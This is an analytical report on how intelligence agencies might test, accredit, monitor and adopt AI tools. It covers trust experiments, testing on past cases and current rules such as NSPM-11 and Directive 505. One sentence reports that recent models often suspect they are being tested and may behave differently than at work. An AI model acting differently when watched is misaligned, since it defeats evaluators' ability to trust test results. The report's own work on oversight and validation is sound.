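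A larger experiment used Facewise, a tool that judges whether two photographs show the same person. Salehi and colleagues analysed results from 146 American airport security officers, who each judged 80 pairs of faces. Each officer decided first, then saw the tool's answer and could change their decision. Officers with the high version gave it higher MAST ratings on all nine criteria and reported more trust in it on one of two questionnaires (4.62 against 4.18 out of 7). They were right 77% of the time, against 75% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

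Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, but officers rated the high version as more accurate. The algorithm was right on about 60% of the hard pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones, or roughly 78% overall. Officers using the tool were about as accurate as the tool would have been alone.

Higher MAST ratings went with higher trust, and differences in MAST ratings accounted for between 31% and 61% of the variation in trust, depending on the group and the questionnaire. Salehi and colleagues conclude that MAST can help in designing systems that people trust, though they caution that higher ratings may not improve performance. But the same people filled in both questionnaires in one sitting, so a good general impression could have raised both scores. The researchers also did not measure whether trust was calibrated. If a high rating raises trust in a tool that is no more accurate,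 it could make over-reliance worse. An agency should therefore not approve a tool on its MAST score alone.

### Two research agendas

The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) set out what American intelligence would need to know before analysts could work closely with AI. It named seven subjects for research:

- how people draw meaning from visualisations of large datasets
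- how information should move through networks of people and machines when some of it is restricted
- how to combine human and machine forecasts
- how such networks affect workload
- what constant monitoring of analysts' work does to their privacy and habits
- how to divide tasks in mixed teams and measure the results
- when machines should interrupt people.

The study recommended testbeds, which are shared environments where researchers can try out tools and ways of working before an agency builds the full system.

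The National Academies' 2022 study of human-AI teams, which focuses on the military, lists 57 research objectives for the following 15 years. The committee warned that a team would do no better than a person or a machine alone unless people could understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. Its testing objectives include finding ways to identify a system's blind spots, retest systems that keep changing, and measure how AI biases human decisions. Even the near-term objectives run until 2027, so it is too early to say any have failed.

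| Question from the agendas | Where later work leaves it |
|---|---|
| Do people and AI do better together than either alone? (2022) | Largely answered for the tasks studied. On average they do not, as Vaccaro and colleagues found |
| Should people see the machine's answer before or after they decide? (2019) | Partly answered. Deciding first reduces over-reliance but does not end it |
| Which explanations help, and when? (2022) | Partly answered. Those that make an answer easy to check look most promising |
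| How should people and machines divide a task? (2019) | Mostly open, for lack of experiments |
| Which measures of trust and teamwork should researchers share? (2022) | Open |
| How can testers find blind spots in systems that keep changing? (2022) | Open, and harder with LLMs |

The lack of shared measures holds back work on the other questions. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues found in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* that many developers use their own test plans and measures, which makes findings difficult to compare. The choice of measure can also change the result. In the Facewise experiment, one standard trust questionnaire showed a significant difference between the versions and another did not. In 2025 Chen and colleagues still described understanding across disciplines as fragmented.

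Most of the answers in the table come from people who are not analysts and who worked for about an hour on tasks with known solutions. These answers are a reasonable guide to what an agency should test first, but they can't replace the agency's own tests.

### Starting with historical cases

A workable sequence of tests starts with past cases whose outcomes the agency knows. Staff rebuild each case file using only what had been written by a certain date, then ask analysts for a judgement. Some analysts have the tool, and the others have their usual searches and colleagues.

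The choice of test cases can decide the result. If every case ended in an invasion, a tool that always warned of one would score 100%, so the set needs cases in which no invasion happened. It also needs hard cases, and an agency should report its results on those separately. The National Academies noted in 2019 that a success rate of 75–80% counted as good in forecasting, but that forecasters often achieved it on easy or moderately hard questions.

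LLMs are also harder to test on past cases, because the outcomes may be in their training data. A model given only the 2002 reports on Iraq might still have learned in training that inspectors later found no stockpiles. Suppose a model learned the outcomes of 40 out of 100 test cases in training and gets all 40 right, then gets 60% of the others right. It will score 76%, although 60% is the better guide to its accuracy on new cases.

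To check whether the model already knows a case, testers can ask it each question without giving it any reports. If it still answers correctly and in detail, they should drop the case. Changing names and dates helps less, because the model may still recognise the story. Even the READIT exercise may now be unsuitable for testing an LLM, since its documents came from a public competition in 2011. Analysts remember famous cases too, so the same precautions apply to the people in the comparison group.

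Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may differ from their behaviour at work.

Questions about future events avoid the problem of memory because nobody can remember the outcome. In forecasting tournaments funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, people estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 October 2011, and the organisers scored the forecasts once each deadline had passed. An agency could put similar questions to analysts with and without a tool, and eventually check their judgements about part of a mystery. This works best for events weeks or months away, so it would not test a judgement about foreign policy in ten years.

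### Running the tool beside existing methods

Next, the tool processes current material while analysts work as usual. They don't see its output until they have finished, and none of it goes into an assessment. The agency can then compare the tool's output with the analysts' findings.

For triage, comparing the tool's results with those of existing methods gives an estimate of its recall, even though nobody knows how many relevant messages there were. Suppose that in one day the tool finds 60 relevant messages and the existing methods find 50, with 30 found by both. The tool found 30 of the 50 messages that analysts found without it, so its recall is about 60%. This assumes that the two methods miss messages independently. If both tend to miss messages with unfamiliar vocabulary, the tool's true recall is lower.

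To test an LLM's drafting, an analyst can write her assessment as usual while the LLM drafts its own from the same reports. Reviewers then score both against the analytic standards without knowing which is which. They should check the key judgements against the reports, because they might otherwise favour the more fluent draft. This duplicates work, so an agency could limit the test to a few weeks and to subjects on which it already produces regular assessments.

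Running the tool in parallel with existing work tests it under current conditions at little risk. This doesn't test the analyst and tool together, because the analyst hasn't yet used the tool.

### Limited release

In a limited release, a few teams use the tool for real work, starting where mistakes are easy to correct. In the Thai live trial, the system interpreted images and recommended referrals in real time, and specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. An intelligence agency could similarly have a second analyst check every output at first, then a random sample once the results are good.

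If the agency gives the tool only to volunteers, it won't know whether good results come from the tool or from the volunteers' enthusiasm. It could have several teams use the tool in alternate weeks, in an order chosen at random, and compare each team's results with and without it. At 20 judgements a week that can later be checked as right or wrong, collecting the 155 cases in the before-and-after design would take about eight weeks.

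Relevant messages should also be as rare in the test as they are in real work. The National Academies cite laboratory studies of breast screening and baggage checks in which people missed more targets when targets were uncommon, partly because they gave up searching sooner. A test in which half the messages are relevant would make analysts look more vigilant than they will be at work. One solution is to plant a few test messages in the normal flow, including some for which the tool's output is deliberately wrong, and count how many mistakes analysts catch. Supervisors would have to log each planted message and remove it before anyone could use it in an assessment.

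### Monitoring after release

Testing has to continue once the tool is in wide use, because the tool, the material and the users all change. The National Academies warn that small changes to software can have unexpected effects, and they want users to test each update before release, particularly if it changes what people see or how the system behaves. In 2022 the Academies' committee found that the US Department of Defense had no system for regularly checking whether its AI still suited the material it processed. It recommended that the Air Force create a maintenance workforce for AI, as it has for aircraft, to look after data, check models and decide when to retrain them.

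For the triage tool, maintenance staff could rerun a fixed set of old messages after every update to check whether the model's results had changed. They would also need to test it on newly labelled messages each month to check whether the smugglers' messages had changed. The developers should not see the fixed set, because they might tune the model to it, and nobody should use it for training.

The National Academies also recommend keeping an incident log where users and supervisors describe the tool's erroneous or unexpected behaviour. A fall in reports could mean that the tool has improved, that analysts have stopped noticing its errors, or that they have stopped reporting them. Planting a known number of mistakes helps the agency tell which explanation is right.

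Before release, the agency should list the test results that would make it restrict or withdraw the tool, and give that list to whoever has the authority to approve the tool. For example, it might return to keyword searches if the tool's measured recall fell below that of keyword searches. Once analysts depend on the tool and have stopped practising the older methods, managers will find it harder to agree that a poor result is bad enough to act on.

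## Who approves a system, and how fast agencies should adopt it

A test may show that a triage tool finds 60% of the relevant messages, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough for real work. In accreditation, a named body makes this decision using minimum requirements it set beforehand. The body records what it approved and why, and can withdraw its approval.

If no named body is responsible for approving a system, the team that bought it will probably judge its own purchase. If nobody sets the requirements before testing, a manager can see a result of 60% and call it a success. A record of the tests lets a second agency see that the system passed on Russian messages but nobody tried it on Arabic ones. Unless someone can withdraw approval, it will stay in force after the conditions that justified it change, for example when a new version replaces the model that the engineers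 tested.

An analyst who knows that a tool has official approval may trust it for tasks on which nobody has tested it, so the approval should name the tasks it covers.

### The Turing Institute's proposal

In April 2024 Hughes and colleagues proposed a formal accreditation programme for AI in British intelligence analysis. At the time, the intelligence agencies had detailed policies on using AI, but the government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems.

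Under the proposal, a central programme would check that a system was robust, secure and transparent, and that it came with a record of its biases and what its makers had done about them. Each organisation would then decide whether the system suited a specific problem, and the central programme would accredit the organisation's process for deciding. PHIA would help write the requirements. Technical authorities in the intelligence community and elsewhere in government would provide the expertise for accreditation and testing.

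This resembles how countries accredit medical laboratories. The accrediting body checks that a laboratory has sound methods, trained staff and good records, without retesting every blood sample. For a translation model, the central programme could establish once that the model was secure, and each agency would test it on the dialects it handles. Participants in the study pointed out that a model may suit only one very specific context, which is a good reason to let people who know the material decide whether the model suits it.

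A tool could meet all the central requirements without helping analysts, because the requirements describe only the system. The organisation's own staff would have to measure whether it helps, perhaps while colleagues pressed them to approve it. The recommendation also doesn't cover when an organisation would lose its accreditation or whether a system would need to be accredited again after an update. A pass with no further detail would not satisfy the officials in the tabletop exercise, one of whom wanted "authoritative statements" on the strengths and limitations of particular models.

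### American rules in late 2026

Congress requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep up-to-date policies on how American intelligence agencies buy, build, use and share AI, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. The director's office (ODNI) cites the intelligence authorisation act for 2023 as one of the legal bases for Directive 505, its January 2025 directive on AI.

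That directive comes close to an accreditation system. Each agency appoints a chief AI officer and sets up a process to approve AI for a given use. Agencies must also enter their models in a shared registry, audit their systems periodically and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. An agency planning a change to its system that could seriously disrupt another agency's work must give at least 30 days' notice. Unlike the Turing proposal, the directive has no central body to accredit the agencies' approval processes.

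ODNI told agencies to use at least the minimum requirements in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the American privacy group EPIC, the framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. Unless ODNI has revised its directive since, agencies still have a procedure for approving systems, but the procedure refers them to a framework that no longer applies.

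NSPM-11 calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, which is close to trustworthiness for a particular task. It sets no threshold that systems must meet. The president left the details to later policies. A governance policy for AI in national security systems is due by 3 September 2026, and standard testing methods are due by 3 October. Some of these methods may stay classified.

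The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* rescinded directives from 1990 and 2022 on the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that an interagency committee now sets the security standards and that the head of the NSA can issue emergency directives. An AI system therefore has to meet these security rules as well as the rules on AI. Interim guidance from 2024 covers the acquisition of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use* notes that this guidance recognises the principles of the 2024 framework, so the guidance may have lapsed along with the framework.

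| Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security directives of 1990 and 2022 | The president has rescinded both |
| Directive 203 on analytic standards (2015) | Still applies |
| AI duties in the authorisation act for 2023 | Still law |
| NSM-25 and its framework (October 2024) | The president rescinded both on 5 June 2026 |
| Interim guidance on foundation models (2024) | Doubtful, because of its link to the framework |
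| Directive 505 on AI (January 2025) | NSPM-11 does not name it, but its minimum practices come from the framework |

Observers disagree about the direction of these changes. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 tells agencies to protect civil liberties without telling them how. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted hearings on whether the rush would leave Americans exposed. But Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as a turn towards caution. Both views can be right, because Klare compares the new orders with the administration's hands-off position in early 2025, while EPIC compares them with the stricter framework of 2024.

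### Who can waive the rules

An approval system needs a way to handle emergencies, but a waiver can defeat the purpose of approval. The Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence staff, revised its AI directive in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that designated officials, including intelligence officials, can approve uses of AI and order an end to uses that break the rules. The chief AI officer can also waive any requirement in the directive, even a ban on a particular use. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons, and the waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

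Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a waiver under the policy needs no independent review, has no expiry date and requires no notice to Congress or the public. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. These are faults in how the department wrote the waiver power, and other American rules avoid some of them. Under Directive 505, an agency that waives a minimum practice must tell the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. Under NSPM-11, an agency can keep using a supplier it would otherwise have to drop for at most a year at a time, and must report this to the White House.

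It also matters whether the people who set the rules are independent of those who want the tools. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. He now has a role in both national AI policy and the intelligence agencies' own rules. That could help settle the overdue details, but an official whose job includes promoting AI may find it harder to refuse a system.

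### Depending on vendors

Agencies increasingly use commercial models, so trusting a tool partly means trusting the company behind it. A vendor can replace a model overnight and make an earlier approval meaningless. The White House wants contracts or other arrangements to prevent companies from disabling or degrading a system that national security staff depend on, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval.

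This would protect an approval, but checking every update takes time. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report from a project by an American and an Australian think tank, expected vendors to update models almost continuously and urged agencies to plan for several updates a year. If a vendor released four versions a year and each needed an eight-week trial with analysts, testing would take 32 weeks a year. The agency could keep using the old version during each trial, but it would adopt each new version at least eight weeks late, and it would need a contract that stopped the vendor from switching the old one off. It would take less time to repeat the full trial once a year, or sooner if an update changed the results on the agency's fixed set of old messages.

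Agencies also have limited access to training data. ODNI's directive calls for minimum standards for documenting the data behind any AI an agency uses, including AI it buys. Participants in the US-Australian project wanted agencies to archive training data and settings for systems used in high-impact assessments, so that someone could later test for bias or repeat a result. A company may refuse to hand over data its competitors would want. Analysts are used to a similar problem with informants who won't name their own contacts. They can still judge such an informant by his past reports, but they have less warning of where he will go wrong.

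The third difficulty is terms of use, which are at the centre of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

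Courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

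Anthropic did not want to supply a model without limits on two uses, and the government did not want to depend on a supplier that could alter a model's behaviour. But any company that trains and updates a model can influence its behaviour, so changing suppliers does not remove the risk that the court accepted. An agency can reduce that risk by keeping a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and testing that copy, though the tests might still miss a fault introduced in training.

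Neither of the disputed uses is all-source analysis, but an analyst who used the same model to translate intercepted messages could still lose it because of a dispute about weapons. NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in models from several vendors, which helps only if the second model is ready for use. Analysts would also have to learn where the new model makes mistakes. An agency that wants protection from losing a model therefore has to test a reserve model on its own material and let some analysts use it regularly.

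### The case for moving fast

CIA Director John Ratcliffe argued for faster adoption in a speech to technology companies on 30 June 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). He said that the agency used to take up to 24 months on average to acquire new technology for general use, and then at least nine more to assess its security, by which time the technology was out of date. He said the CIA now aimed to complete most acquisitions within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year. It would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course, because no approach is free of risk. He also said that good intelligence would always require human judgement.

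Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, thinks that advances in generative AI are increasing the pressure on agencies to radically change how they meet their customers' demands. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he warns that without that change the American intelligence community may become obsolete "before it knows it". It might be slow to notice because a policymaker who found official assessments too slow could start asking a commercial chatbot instead. Participants in Hughes and colleagues' study had already noticed decision-makers asking for more forecasts as private companies got better at producing them.

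The US-Australian project reached similar conclusions in 2024, after workshops held simultaneously in Canberra and Washington. It found that managers in both countries had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. It called their concerns about the technology well founded at the time, but urged them to plan for what models would do in three to five years. Its five recommendations were to:

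- design systems for continuous improvements in AI models
- start automating parts of the analytic workflow now
- build teams that combine the strengths of people and machines
- train analysts in AI and reward those who learn to use it early
- develop shared American and Australian standards and ways of evaluating AI.

The forecast has held up well, judging by the rise in models' scores on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. An agency that had planned its purchases only around the models of 2024 would now have outdated systems. But a correct forecast about models doesn't show that analysts reach better judgements with them. The project also suggests cutting layers of management review if AI lets analysts check their own sourcing, which could remove people who catch the AI's mistakes.

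The argument for speed also depends on what agencies are missing now. One official told Hughes and colleagues that failing to use AI on growing volumes of data could lead to an intelligence failure. Each month without a working triage tool prolongs the risk that a warning of an attack goes unnoticed in a message nobody has time to read, although an inquiry is less likely to blame the lack of a tool than a faulty one.

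### The case for validating first

People who want systems validated before agencies adopt them doubt that current methods are ready for the job. In 2024, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* called putting generative AI into the most sensitive systems "irresponsible, at best", because the applications were brittle and untested. It accepted that they might save time. Its larger concern was that agencies would come to depend on them and so become vulnerable. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens the charge of brittleness but makes dependence more likely.

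The essay *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026) argues that models already take part in analysts' reasoning, but that current policy doesn't establish how to validate a machine's judgements or audit its influence on an assessment. Better models do not close this gap. The essay also calls on intelligence leaders to act quickly, so it is possible to want validation without wanting delay.

People's jobs partly predict which side they take. In the US-Australian workshops, technologists, some of whom represented companies that sell to the agencies, expected AI to transform analysis. People who had worked as analysts or alongside them mostly wanted guardrails and gradual adoption. The technologists knew more than these practitioners about how the models were likely to develop, but less about how agencies work. The vendors also stood to gain from faster adoption, and some practitioners may have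 been protecting familiar routines.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Ratcliffe was describing delays in buying technology and assessing its security, and an agency can shorten both without skipping tests of whether analysts do better with a tool. If the CIA added an eight-week trial to a six-month acquisition, it would still acquire technology about two years faster than it did before. It couldn't run such a trial for each of 400 acquisitions, so it would have to choose those where a mistake could change an assessment.

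### How soon an agency would notice a bad tool

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether analysts will notice mistakes as they use a tool. Correcting course works if they notice that the tool is failing. They will notice if a search tool crashes or returns nonsense, but may not notice if it misses a tenth more messages than before.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 70% chance that a new triage tool will help analysts find 30 more relevant messages a day. It thinks there is a 30% chance that they will find 40 fewer, because they will stop running keyword searches that worked better. A 60-day test would show whether analysts find more or fewer messages with the tool.

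| Approach | Average gain over a year |
|---|---|
| Test for 60 days, then use the tool only if it helps | about 6,400 messages |
| Use it at once, and drop a bad tool after 60 days | about 6,900 |
| Use it at once, and drop a bad tool after 180 days | about 5,500 |
| Use it at once, and never notice that it is bad | about 3,300 |

With these numbers, starting at once is better than testing first only if the agency would notice a bad tool within 105 days. The calculation treats every message as equally valuable, so it understates the harm if the tool tends to miss the most important messages, such as those from an adversary who has studied the tool.

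The agency can also test the tool by running it beside the existing searches and letting analysts read the extra messages after finishing their usual work. They will lose almost no warnings during the test, though the additional reading will take time. This works for triage because the tool leads analysts to original messages that they can judge for themselves. It wouldn't work for a draft assessment, where the machine's output is itself in doubt.

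### Uses both sides could accept

Practitioners in the US-Australian workshops thought AI could already help to prioritise material, test hypotheses and perform simple, low-risk functions. The project's own recommendations are largely compatible with this view. They include trying tools in a safe environment first and setting stricter requirements for riskier uses.

| Use | Would analysts notice its errors? | Likely positions |
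|---|---|---|
| Translating foreign broadcasts, with the original attached | Yes, if a linguist checks a sample | Both sides accept it now |
| Summarising reports, with links to the passages | Yes, if they open the links | Both accept it, with spot checks |
| Triage beside keyword searches | Partly, because the searches reveal some misses | Both accept it now |
| Triage instead of keyword searches | Rarely | One side would start, the other would test first |
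| Drafting key judgements about a foreign leader's plans | Perhaps not for months, if ever | They disagree |

The last use is difficult for both sides. An agency can't correct course quickly when it may take a year to learn whether a judgement was right. It also can't fully validate a system for such judgements, since there are few past cases to test it on, and the agency has never held its human analysts to that standard.

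The accrediting body could approve a system provisionally. It would let two or three teams use the system for drafting on named subjects, and require analysts to write down their own judgement before using it. The approval would lapse after six months unless the body renewed it on the evidence collected by then. Managers who had come to depend on the system would have to make a case for keeping it, and the agency could stop using it without proof that it had failed.
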